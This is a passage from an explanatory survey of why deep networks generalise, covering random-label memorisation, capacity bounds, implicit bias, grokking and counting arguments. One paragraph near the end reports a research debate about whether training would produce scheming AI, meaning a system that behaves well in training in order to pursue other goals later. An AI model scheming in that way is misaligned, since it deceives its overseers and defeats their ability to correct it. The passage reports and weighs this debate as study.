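Stopping the unregularised network's training at its best point would have given a test accuracy of 63.16% instead of 59.80%, but the higher figure is biased upwards because the researchers chose that point using the test set.

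Zhang et al. (2017) concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a small generalisation gap. The claim that it is unnecessary is true in a limited sense. Without any regularisers, a network trained on ImageNet was still right about 600 times as often as random guessing, but its error rate was 40% instead of 22%. Few engineers would call regularisation unnecessary given that difference. The experiment does show that regularisers don't account for most of a network's ability to predict.

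Whether regularisers stop a network from fitting random labels depends on their strength. With weight decay at the usual settings, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels, while AlexNet failed to converge. A strong enough penalty would stop any network from fitting any data, because it would drive all the weights towards zero. Regularisers also reduce memorisation without preventing it. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) measured how well an extra output layer could learn random labels while the rest of the network learned the real task. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains towards slightly less certain targets, each lowered the extra layer's accuracy.

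### A network that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorising takes surprisingly few weights. For any $n$ distinct points, each consisting of $d$ numbers, and any $n$ target values, a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can output exactly the target value at every point.

The network first reduces each input $x$ to a single number, its projection $\langle a, x\rangle$, by multiplying each coordinate by a weight and adding up the results. Each hidden unit $j$ subtracts a threshold $b_j$ from the projection and outputs the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. This is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common kind in modern networks. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

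$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(\langle a, x\rangle - b_j,\ 0)$$

The $d$ weights in $a$, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights make $2n + d$ parameters. The proof sets them in four steps.

1. Choose $a$ so that no two points have the same projection. For any two distinct points, the choices of $a$ that make their projections equal form a flat surface through the origin with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Finitely many such surfaces cannot fill the space, so a suitable $a$ exists, and nearly any random choice will do.
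2. Number the points in order of their projections, $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$, and place one threshold below each point and above the one before it, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$.
3. Point $i$ lies above the thresholds $b_1, \dots, b_i$ and below all the others, so only the first $i$ hidden units respond to it. The output at the first point depends on $w_1$ alone, the output at the second on $w_1$ and $w_2$, and so on.
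4. Solve for the output weights in order. When the turn of $w_i$ comes, the earlier weights are already fixed, and $w_i$ only has to make up the difference between their combined output and the target $y_i$. This requires dividing by $x_i - b_i$, which is never zero.

Suppose three points have projections 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2. At the first point the hidden units output 1, 0 and 0, at the second 2, 1 and 0, and at the third 3, 2 and 1. The output weights must satisfy

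$$\begin{aligned} w_1 &= 1\\ 2w_1 + w_2 &= 0\\ 3w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

The first equation gives $w_1 = 1$, the second $w_2 = -2$, and the third $3 - 4 + w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 2$. Two of the thresholds coincide with points instead of lying strictly between them, but the construction still works because a unit outputs zero at its own threshold.

Changing the third label from 1 to 0 changes only $w_3$, from 2 to 1. Each weight after the first corrects the output of the earlier units so that the network fits one more label. With the original labels, the output zigzags between the points and rises without limit beyond the last one. At a projection of 10 it reaches 8, although no label is larger than 1.

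For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the ten classes coded as the numbers 0 to 9, the construction needs 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem is also stronger than a statement about VC dimension, because this network can fit every labelling of every set of $n$ distinct points, whereas the one-parameter sine rule can shatter only some sets of each size. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. The evidence that gradient descent finds weights that fit the labels comes from experiments.

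Later constructions use smaller networks. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that with a second hidden layer, on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ hidden units are enough for most datasets, although there are still about $n$ connections between the two layers. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) reduces the number of weights to about $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, provided that no two points lie too close together. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) shows that transformers, the networks behind language models, can assign one label to each of $n$ sequences with the same order of weights.

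Using fewer weights means storing each one more precisely. There are $2^n$ ways to put two labels on $n$ points, so the weights must hold at least $n$ bits in total to fit any labelling. If 224 weights store the labels of 50,000 points, each needs about 224 bits on average, while an ordinary weight has 32. Vardi and colleagues proved that such long weights are unavoidable when the number of weights grows more slowly than the number of points.

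Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, describe one such construction, a lookup table built from ReLU units. It projects the points onto a line, divides them into blocks, and writes all the inputs of a block into one long binary number and all its labels into another. For a new input, the network finds the right block, reads out the stored inputs one group at a time, and returns the label of the one that matches. They also report that if the points may lie exponentially close together, the number of weights must again grow in proportion to $n$, even with only two labels.

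### Why three standard explanations fail

The random-label experiment counts against any explanation of generalisation based on a quantity that is the same for true and random labels. The network, photographs, algorithm and settings stayed the same, but the generalisation gap rose from 14 points to 90. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if effective capacity were low, meaning that training could reach only a simple set of models, the gap would be small. The unavoidable test error on random labels would then have come with high training error, but the experiment did not find this.

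VC dimension is the clearest case. A class that can fit all labellings of the training images has a VC dimension at least as large as the number of images, and Vapnik's bound is already useless when the VC dimension is 37% of that number. The experiment tried only a few random labellings, but if there were two labels and the network could fit fewer than half of all labellings, random draws would soon have included one it could not fit. A class that can produce more than half of the labellings of $n$ points must shatter at least $n/2$ of them, by the same counting theorem that limits low-capacity classes, and this is still above the 37% level.

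A more refined measure, Rademacher complexity, depends on the actual inputs instead of the worst possible ones. This matters because photographs might be easier to deal with than arbitrary points. Take $n$ inputs, toss a coin for each to get a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and find the model in the class $F$ that agrees best with the coins:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

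Each term is $+1$ where the model matches the coin flip and $-1$ where it doesn't. A class with a single model scores 0, because a fixed model matches half the flips on average. If the best model typically matches 60% of the flips, the score is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$.

Becker and colleagues quote the guarantee that follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(F) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

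With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.04. If a model makes no training errors and its class has a complexity of 0.2, the bound on its risk is 24%.

If the class can fit every labelling, the best model matches all the coins every time, and the complexity is exactly 1, the highest possible value. The $2n + d$ construction makes it exactly 1 for any distinct inputs, and the experiments suggest it is about 1 for the models that gradient descent reaches on real photographs. The guaranteed upper bound on the risk is then greater than 1. The 2021 reprint applies the measure to the models' losses instead of their outputs, which halves the maximum under the zero-one loss, but the corresponding bound doubles the complexity term, so the conclusion is the same.

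Gradient descent may miss the best model in a class, so its accuracy on random labels can underestimate the class's complexity but not overestimate it. Fitting random labels is therefore good evidence of high capacity, but AlexNet's failure to fit them under weight decay may only mean that optimisation failed.

Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the hypothesis class. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing one example in any training set changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most $\beta$. Its average generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$. Networks trained on random CIFAR-10 labels have a gap of 0.9, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.9. The same $\beta$ applies to every training set, so the bound for true labels is also at least 0.9, although the gap there is 0.14. Zhang and colleagues noted that an earlier proof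 of stability for stochastic gradient descent allowed only a very few passes over the data, whereas their networks were trained for many.

*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the Alignment Forum, describes how these results ended researchers' hopes of proving useful bounds by finding the right measure of simplicity. The author concedes that the title exaggerates, and says the results undermine only measures that depend solely on the class of models and data-independent properties of the algorithm. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a similar caveat from Belkin, that the random-label results don't exclude bounds that depend on the data, such as those based on how far examples lie from the decision boundary.

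### Repetitions with newer networks

The basic result has held up well. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports training fully connected networks, convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18 on shuffled labels, using datasets from MNIST to a reduced version of ImageNet. But a network can be too small for its data. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM, a network that reads its input one element at a time, could not fit random labels because it lacked the capacity to memorise everything.

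In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured how many times a network must see each CIFAR-10 example to memorise it. They estimated from fitted curves that, on the full training set, a convolutional network reaches 95% training accuracy after about 12 passes with true labels, 36 with random labels and 31 with random pixels. The threefold slowdown agrees with the small factor that Zhang and colleagues found. Surprisingly, the number of passes fell as the training set grew, even though learning one random label doesn't help with another. Part of the reason may be that a larger training set means more weight updates per pass. But for random labels the decline persisted when the researchers scaled up the batches to keep the number of updates per pass about constant, and they did not find the mechanism. With random pixels and the scaled batches, the same network failed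 to memorise the larger sets within 100 passes, so how easily a network memorises noise depends on the training settings.

Becker and colleagues extended the test to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They trained it on ImageNet with the true labels and added an output layer to predict a random label for each photograph. Only this layer was trained on the random labels, yet it predicted about 70% of them by the end of training. It could not learn them from the features of an untrained network, so the ability came from training on the real task. Features from the later layers identified individual photographs well enough to predict random labels, while features from the first layer predicted almost none.

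*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites measurements in which transformers trained on lists of facts stored about 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures to each fact and 2 bits after 1,000. The 21 kilobytes of random CIFAR-10 labels amount to only 0.1 bits per weight in Inception. If convolutional networks have a similar capacity, Inception used only a small part of it to fit those labels.

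Networks trained on random labels can be confidently wrong on new inputs. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different random starting weights. All 20 agreed on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The class a network predicted for a given new image depended on its starting weights, with all ten classes about equally likely. The networks would have agreed if they had worked by finding the most similar training image under some shared measure of similarity. Networks trained on true labels did largely agree on new images.

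Random labels leave no relationship between image and label to learn, but the photographs still have edges, textures and shapes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, so the networks had learned something useful about images while memorising. In other settings it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised to the random labels.

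## How does training choose among networks that all fit perfectly?

Training a large network on true labels tends to find weights that predict well on new images, even though other weights would fit the same labels and be useless on new images. Researchers have looked for the inductive bias responsible in both the training algorithm and the networks themselves.

### Why every learner needs a bias

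According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than any other on average over all conceivable tasks. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which somebody predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. Always predicting "tasty" leads to no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one, so the average error rate is one half. Every other rule, even expecting the opposite of yesterday, has the same distribution of mistakes, because each prediction is wrong in half of the histories that are still possible.

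David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the general result for classification in the 1990s. With two labels, every learner's error on inputs outside its training set averages one half over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

This average gives every history the same weight, so it treats each day's oatmeal as a fair coin toss unrelated to the days before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that random data almost never contain a pattern. Fewer than one in $10^{29}$ random strings of bits has a description at least 100 bits shorter than the string. Real labels are different. Those of CIFAR-10, for example, compress well with the help of a trained network, which let the researchers rule out that they were random.

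The theorem still implies that a learner beats guessing only if its bias suits the task. Wolpert writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that performance depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the real world. A suitable bias need not be narrow. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tabular data on airline delays and clicks into images, and convolutional networks designed for photographs still generalised on them.

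### Gradient descent finds the shortest fit

Linear regression is the clearest case of a bias that comes from the training algorithm alone. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is $\langle w, x\rangle$. The loss on example $i$ is half the squared error, and its slope with respect to the weights is

$$\left(\langle w, x_i\rangle - y_i\right)x_i$$

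The slope is a number times the input, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. If the weights start at zero, then after any number of steps they have the form

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i x_i = X^{\top}\alpha$$

where the rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs. The weights never leave the span of the inputs, meaning the set of all their weighted sums. If training reaches a perfect fit, $Xw = y$, and substituting gives

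$$XX^{\top}\alpha = y$$

This is a system of $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, however many weights the model has. If no input is a weighted sum of the others, the system has exactly one solution.

That solution is the minimum-norm interpolator, the shortest of all the weight vectors that fit the data. Any other perfect fit equals $w + v$ for some nonzero $v$ with $Xv = 0$. Such a $v$ is at right angles to every training input, and therefore to $w$, which is a weighted sum of training inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|w+v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, so the other fit is longer.

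Suppose there is a single training example, $x = (2, 1)$ with $y = 5$. The perfect fits are the points on the line $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$, such as $(0,5)$, $(1,3)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Gradient descent starts at $(0,0)$, where the prediction is 5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, it adds $0.1 \times 5 \times (2,1) = (1, 0.5)$, which raises the prediction to 2.5. The next step leads to $(1.5, 0.75)$ and a prediction of 3.75. Each step halves the error, and the weights approach $(2,1)$. The squared length of this solution is 5, compared with 25 for $(0,5)$ and 10 for both $(1,3)$ and $(3,-1)$.

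The choice of solution affects predictions on new inputs. The input $(1,-2)$ is at right angles to the training example, so the data contain no information about it. The solution $(2,1)$ predicts 0 for it, while $(0,5)$ predicts $-10$ and $(3,-1)$ predicts 5. Training's tendency to find short weights is an implicit bias, because the objective has no term that favours them.

The result depends on the starting point. From $(1,-2)$, the same steps lead to $(3,-1)$, because training moves the weights only along the direction $(2,1)$ and leaves their component perpendicular to it unchanged.

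The scale of the inputs also matters. In the solution $(2,1)$, the first input number contributes 4 of the 5 units of the prediction because it is twice as large as the second. Recording the second number in units ten times smaller would change the input to $(2,10)$, and the second number would then contribute 4.8 of the 5 units.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show how this can produce a preference for simple curves. They fit curves with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. Higher-degree polynomials typically have smaller values, so they need larger weights to have the same effect. At degree 10 the weight must be about 4.6 times the weight on the constant polynomial. (They put it at ten times, but the averages they start from give $\sqrt{21}$.) Gradient descent therefore fits as much as it can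 with low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones for the rest.

A short weight vector (one with a small norm) does not guarantee a good model. Zhang and colleagues computed minimum-norm fits to MNIST using a kernel, a similarity measure that makes the fit equivalent to regression on a much longer list of features. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, although it raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. Norms are comparable only between fits that use the same features. How much noisy labels harm the minimum-norm fit depends on the distribution of the inputs.

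Among deep networks, the derivation applies most directly to extremely wide ones. According to Lavie and colleagues, the weights of such a network can stay so close to their starting values that it behaves like linear regression on fixed features, which is called the lazy regime. Ordinary networks are often far from this regime, and their features change during training.

### Classifiers and the widest margin

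Engineers usually train classifiers with a loss that never reaches zero. For two classes, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, lengthening its weight vector always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow forever, and training has no shortest solution to reach.

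The direction of the weights does settle, and it alone determines which class the model predicts. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that whenever some linear rule without an offset separates the two classes, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

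where the remainder $\rho(t)$ becomes negligible next to $\ln t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the dividing surface whose distance to the closest training example is as large as possible. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, maximum margin plays the role in classification that minimum norm plays in regression.

This is because the loss falls off exponentially with distance from the dividing surface. When the weights have length 10, an example at distance 1 from the surface affects the next step with a strength of about $e^{-10}$, and an example at distance 2 with about $e^{-20}$, which is 22,000 times weaker. As the weights grow, only the closest examples still matter, and training turns the surface until it is as far from them as possible.

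Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is slow. After $t$ steps, the loss has shrunk in proportion to $1/t$, but the distance to that direction has usually shrunk only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss a thousandfold but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggested that this is why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors.

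Other optimisers have other biases. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, also maximises a margin, but one in which the length of the weights is the sum of their absolute values.

For deep networks, the known results are weaker. They mostly concern homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) showed that the margin of such a network starts to rise once its training accuracy is perfect, and that the direction of its weights can settle only at points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the widest margin. Other solutions may also satisfy these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds the widest margin.

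Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended this to Adam and Muon, two optimisers used to train large language models. Adam leads to a margin defined relative to the largest single weight, and Muon to one defined relative to how much each layer can stretch its input. The paper's main theorems assume that the units are smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU, that the learning rate shrinks over time, and that the direction of the weights converges. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends similar margin results to some non-homogeneous networks.

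These theorems also hold for random labels that the model can fit, so a bias towards wide margins can be only part of the reason why networks trained on real labels generalise.

### Simple patterns before wrong labels

Experiments also show what a network learns before it reaches the solutions that the theorems describe. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained a network on real images for a single pass over the data, and repeated this from 100 different sets of random weights. After that pass, the network almost always classified some images correctly and others incorrectly. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images evidently share patterns that some of them fit better than others.

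They then corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data. With corrupted labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. They also measured the share of images for which some imperceptible change would alter the network's classification. That share rose sharply while the network was fitting the noise, a sign that the class boundaries were becoming more intricate.

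Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the two phases on MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with about 670,000 weights on 60,000 images, gave some of the images wrong labels, and tracked the network's predictions for them.

| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true label after 5 passes | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 passes |
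|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

After five passes through the training data, the network still usually predicted the true labels of the mislabelled examples. Test accuracy peaked within about the first six passes. By the end of training, the network had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

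Even in the bottom row, the true label is the most common one. A fifth of the images of a seven are labelled "7", while each wrong digit appears on only about 9% of them. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) summarises Liu and colleagues' explanation that the correct labels dominate the overall slope of the loss early in training. Correct labels on similar images push the weights in the same direction, while the effects of scattered wrong labels partly cancel out.

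Linear regression shows the same effect. With training inputs $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and a step length of 0.1, each full step removes 90% of the error on the first example but only 10% of the error on the second. After ten steps, the first error is negligible and 35% of the second remains. Similarly, training fits a pattern shared by many examples faster than a quirk of a single example.

Networks also seem to learn coarse statistics of the data before finer ones. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on artificial data that matched the real training data only in simple statistics, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels. The networks classified these data well early in training but later lost this ability.

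Networks sometimes fit wrong labels before correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that did this while learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, from examples that included some wrong answers. A network trained on MNIST showed a similar order early in training when each step used the whole training set. The proposed reason is that a wrong label can produce a larger individual correction than a right one. The order therefore depends on the task and the training procedure, and the evidence for learning patterns first is most extensive for training on small batches of photographs.

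### Perfect fits without stochastic gradient descent

Many theorists have suspected that the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which comes from choosing examples at random, steers training towards good solutions. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tested this by computing every step from the entire training set. A ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, reached 95.67% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a highly tuned stochastic baseline. On a fixed, tenfold enlarged version of the training set, plain full-batch training reached 88.44%. Limiting the size of the steps and adding a penalty raised this to 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for stochastic training. Noise is therefore unnecessary, but full-batch training needed an explicit regulariser to replace some of its effect. In a smaller experiment, Johannsen's *Implicit Regularization and Generalization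 in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found that small batches had an advantage of 1.61 percentage points over large ones.

Chiang and colleagues (2022) went further and removed gradient descent altogether, drawing random weights repeatedly until they fit the training data. Wilson (2025) reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that these networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If a random perfect fit usually generalises well, then fits that generalise well must occupy most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) had already proposed this explanation in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*.

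Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of it. Suppose that a small network, $w$ units wide and $d$ layers deep, computes the right answers. Now take a larger network, $W$ wide and $D$ deep, and draw its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit $n$ examples. With high probability, its error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the width of the large network roughly quadruples its number of weights but only doubles this bound.

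The proof relies on the large network's spare units. A large network can contain a copy of the small one and multiply the outputs of all its other units by weights close to zero. The remaining weights of those units then hardly matter and can take almost any value, so each good small network corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. Large networks that memorise many labels separately need more of their weights to have particular values, so they occupy a far smaller volume.

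The theorem also covers wrong labels, but its guarantee is weaker. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training labels is wrong, the bound is of the order of $W\epsilon$, so it guarantees nothing for a network 100 units wide once 1% of the labels are wrong.

Experiments on the volume explanation disagree. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Peleg and Hein (2024) found that randomly drawn networks did worse than trained ones, and attributed the earlier result to choices of initialisation and loss. Peleg and Hein's training sets had at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used far more data and a different method of estimating volumes, and found that typical perfect fits did about as well as trained networks or better. In one case, the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

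Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, using networks whose weights were all $+1$ or $-1$. The smallest had 75,958 weights. They estimated how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. Drawing random networks until one fits is infeasible for larger training sets, because guessing among ten classes would label even 30 examples correctly only about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. They therefore used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations it has rarely visited, and inferred the counts from how strongly it had to favour them. The advantage of gradient descent over random perfect fits generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. This could reconcile the earlier results, though 600 images is a small training set and real networks don't have binary weights.

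The volume of good fits depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang's result holds with a different loss function but disappears when an "unbiased" architecture replaces the ordinary network. Ordinary networks with random weights compute simple functions, so the few that fit the data tend to be simple too. Goldblum and colleagues also found that language models favoured simple number sequences even before training. Pakman and colleagues see the large volume of good fits as a consequence of this bias towards simple functions, not as a rival explanation. Whether the bias explains the success of deep networks is a separate question.

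Wilson contrasts such "soft" biases with hard restrictions. A convolutional network must apply the same detectors everywhere in an image. A vision transformer has no such restriction, yet after training it can respond more consistently than a convolutional network when an object moves. Wilson argues that adding parameters strengthens the soft bias, because simple solutions then fill a larger share of the parameter space.

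### What remains of the starting weights

In the regression example, training from $(1,-2)$ gave a worse fit than training from zero, and more steps could not have fixed it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5.

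With stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and 128 images per step, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every starting scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes left this difference almost unchanged. With Adam and Muon, test accuracy varied by about 4 percentage points across the scales. With a standard recipe of a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, stochastic gradient descent reached 94.2% test accuracy, with no measurable difference between scales.

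In regression, weight decay can have this effect because it multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step, including the part that the data never change. With a step length of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so 37% of that part remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. Consistent with this, Das and colleagues found that the number of passes is a poor measure of how much of the starting point remains, and that the accumulated strength of the regularisation predicts it better.

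These results limit how much the volume explanation can account for. Networks that fit the same photographs perfectly differed by more than 35 percentage points in test accuracy, which would not happen if the choice of training algorithm hardly mattered.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data perfectly long before it predicts new data well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, using small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. One table contained division modulo 97, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 96. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could not use its digits. They trained on half of the table and tested on the other half.

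The network's training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. Weight decay helped more than most other changes to training, and it more than halved the data the network needed to generalise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens between memorisation and generalisation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. The trained network turned each number into an angle and added the angles. A full turn leads back to the start, just as 113 counts as 0, so the sums 130 and 17 give the same angle.

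The network memorised the training pairs in about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually developed the circular method, but test accuracy stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Weight decay then removed the memorised part within a few thousand more passes, and test accuracy rose suddenly.

The leading explanation, set out by Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, is that memorising requires larger weights for every additional example, while a general rule requires the same weights however many examples there are. With enough data, the rule therefore needs smaller weights. The network memorises first because memorising is faster to learn. Once the training error is nearly zero, weight decay has more influence than the loss and moves the network towards the solution with smaller weights. As in the minimum-norm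 result, training favours small weights among perfect fits, but here the penalty is explicit.

Weight decay can't fully explain grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking without it in networks that began in the lazy regime and fitted the data with their initial features before learning better ones.

### The argument from counting

There is a simple argument that training ought to produce networks that generalise badly. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can be labelled in $10^{10{,}000}$ ways, and a large enough network can produce any of these labellings while fitting the training set perfectly. Only one labelling is entirely right, and a typical one is wrong for about 90% of the images. Most perfect fits therefore generalise badly, so we should expect training to find a bad one. Soudry and colleagues accepted that most minima of the training objective "will not generalize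 well", and concluded that the optimiser must favour the good ones.

The premise is true if every labelling counts equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes. The conclusion does not follow, because training does not pick all labellings with equal probability.

In linear regression, gradient descent chooses among perfect fits deterministically, however many there are. For the single example $x = (2,1)$, $y = 5$, gradient descent from zero always reaches the weights $(2,1)$, even though fewer than 1% of the perfect fits with weights between $-100$ and $100$ lie within a distance of 1 from that point.

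In neural networks, the argument can fail even when the choice is random. Some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others, so drawing weights at random is different from drawing labellings at random. Madhow and Wang's theorem makes this precise for data that a small network can explain. Counting weight settings instead of labellings reverses the prediction, at least when the training set is large enough.

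Some networks fit the training data perfectly but generalise poorly, and training sometimes finds them, as it did with the networks that had large starting weights. Counting such networks does not show how often training finds them.

The same dispute has arisen over whether advanced AI systems would scheme, meaning that they would behave well in training only to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, discussed the argument that training is likely to produce a schemer because many different goals would lead a system to scheme and few would not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks always overfit, which is false. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected that they should have counted programs or weight settings instead of functions. Hubinger argued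 that simple functions can be produced by many more of these, so the count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Carlsmith's own case rested on a looser claim, that there are enough ways to end up with a schemer for the possibility to deserve substantial weight unless something in training works against it. Because neural networks do generalise, a count that treats all functions as equally likely must be wrong. Whether training favours scheming still depends on how simple the goals that lead to it are for a network to represent, and on what the training rewards.

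## Can any bound tell learning from memorising?

Vapnik's bound gives no guarantee for a large network because it has to cover every function the network could compute. A better bound would be small for networks that have learned something and large for networks that have only memorised. Some theorists have tried to get one by applying uniform convergence only to the models that training tends to produce. Others use bounds that grow with the length of a model's description.

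### Noisy labels put a floor under the gap

Suppose that noise in the labels puts the Bayes risk at $q$. The generalisation gap of a model $f$ that interpolates the training data is then

$$R(f) - \hat{R}(f) = R(f) - 0 \ge q$$

More data cannot close the gap between training and test error when a network fits noisy labels perfectly. If half of the CIFAR-10 labels are replaced at random, about 45% are wrong. A network that fits them all has a gap of at least about 45 percentage points on equally noisy test data, whether it trained on 50,000 images or 50 million, so no valid bound on the gap can be smaller than that.

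A bound of exactly $q$ would be the best possible guarantee for such models. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that bounds for them must be vacuous, meaning that they guarantee nothing. But it is hard to get a bound close enough to $q$ to be useful. Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021) describes a two-class task in which 80% of the labels are coin tosses, so the Bayes risk is 40% and guessing gives 50%. A useful bound must fall between the two, so it can be at most 1.25 times the Bayes risk, and typical bounds contain constants and logarithmic factors much too large for this. Yet kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, have come close to the Bayes risk on such data while interpolating it.

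### Bounds that grow with the data

The noise argument has no force when the labels are clean, since $q$ is then zero. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a problem that arises even then. After the random-label experiments, many theorists had replaced the number of weights in their bounds with measures of the weights' size. Ignoring logarithms, one such bound on the gap is proportional to

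$$\frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\Delta\prod_{k=1}^{d}\|W_k\|$$

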